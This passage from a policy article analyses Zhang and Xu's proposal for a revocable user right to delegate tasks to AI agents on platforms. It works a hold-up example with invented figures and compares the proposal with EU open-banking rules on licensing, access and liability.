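Liability rules apply after something has gone wrong. Zhang and Xu ask who should decide beforehand whether a user may send an agent. They propose a "delegation right" that the user could revoke and that would stay within the account's existing powers. It wouldn't let an agent defeat CAPTCHAs, evade payment security or expose other people's data beyond the task.

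Their argument rests on an economic model in which the user, the agent maker and the platform each invest before they know how they will divide the gains. For example, the agent maker adapts its software to the platform, and the platform builds fraud detection. The three parties then share the gains according to the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all possible orders in which the three could join the project.

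Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shopping agent would create $12 million of benefits, and its maker must first spend $5 million adapting it to a shop. If the shop can veto the agent, there are no benefits unless the user, the agent maker and the shop all take part. If users have a right to delegate, suppose the user and the agent maker could create $9 million of benefits without the shop's cooperation.

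| Share of the $12 million | The shop has a veto | The user has a right to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Users | $4 million | $5.5 million |
| Agent maker, before its $5 million cost | $4 million | $5.5 million |
| Shop | $4 million | $1 million |

With the veto, the agent maker would lose $1 million, so it doesn't build the agent, even though the project's value would exceed the adaptation cost by $7 million. Economists call this a hold-up problem. With a right to delegate, the agent maker makes $500,000 and builds the agent.

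But suppose the agent would also cause $2 million of harm to other people, and $300,000 of safeguards would prevent it. The agent maker has little reason to pay for the safeguards if it doesn't bear the harm. Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents that meet standards for user authorisation, record-keeping, rate limits, data use and security. Certified agents would get protected access, and the platform could still refuse any others. In this example, the agent maker would pay for the safeguards and still make $200,000, but it would abandon the project if meeting the standards cost more than $500,000.

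The example also shows why platforms object. The shop's share falls from $4 million to $1 million, so it would no longer be worth the shop spending $2 million to detect fraud by agents. Certification doesn't solve this problem unless someone pays the shop. A fee could do that, but if the shop set the fee, it could charge enough to keep agents out, as the European Commission suspected Meta of doing.

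Zhang and Xu accept that platform control can be better where security, privacy or harm to outsiders matters most. They favour delegation more when the agent creates much of the value and users could get around a ban anyway. Their simulations use values they chose and aren't estimates for a real dispute, so the model can't show which rule would be best for Amazon or WhatsApp.

Still, the conditions help distinguish the two. A shopping agent could meet them fairly easily if it identified itself and kept good records. Limiting data use would be hard with OpenClaw linked to a personal WhatsApp account, because the linked device receives every conversation. Certification can't guarantee that an agent won't leak a message, so the friend would still need a rule about who pays if one does.

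### What open banking required

European law has already dealt with a similar dispute. Before 2018, services such as Germany's Sofort made payments for customers by logging in to their online bank accounts with their passwords. German banks' terms restricted this, but the country's competition authority ruled those terms illegal in 2016. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which applied from January 2018, then gave customers a right to use such services under certain conditions.

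| Rule for banking services | How it could apply to agents |
|---|---|
| The company needed a licence or registration, with insurance or a comparable guarantee | It would suit a company such as Perplexity, but a person running OpenClaw at home has no company behind them to license |
| The service had to identify itself to the bank | Signed web requests could do this for shops, but a linked WhatsApp device has no equivalent |
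| The bank couldn't insist on a contract with the service, and had to justify a security refusal to the regulator | A shop couldn't refuse an agent just to protect its advertising |
| Without the customer present, a service could check an account four times a day unless the bank agreed to more | A fixed limit would work for checking prices, but less well for answering messages |

The directive's liability rule may be its most useful part. If a customer reported an unauthorised payment, the bank normally had to refund it by the end of the next business day, even if an outside payment service had started it. The bank could then recover the money from that service if it was responsible. Customers didn't have to work out which company had made the mistake before getting their money back.

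But that refund covered payments the customer hadn't authorised. The customer normally approved each payment's amount and recipient, so it was fairly easy to tell whether a payment was authorised. Someone who tells an agent to buy ink has authorised it to choose the cartridge, so an order for the wrong one may count as authorised. To protect that user, lawmakers would need a different rule, such as a short period in which the user could cancel an agent's order at the agent maker's expense.

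The banks' experience also supports some of the platforms' worries about investment. Banks had to build or adapt interfaces for companies that might compete with them, generally without charging for access, and those companies often complained that the interfaces worked badly. A right of access for agents would need enforceable interface standards, and perhaps a regulated fee to pay for the interface.

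Open banking is least helpful as a model for private messages. A bank statement includes other people's names and payments, but a chat contains far more of what they have said. Bank refunds also go to the account holder, whereas in the WhatsApp example the friend suffered the loss and has no account with the agent maker or the model vendor. An insurance requirement modelled on the banking rules would help the friend only if the law also let people outside the arrangement claim for this kind of financial loss.
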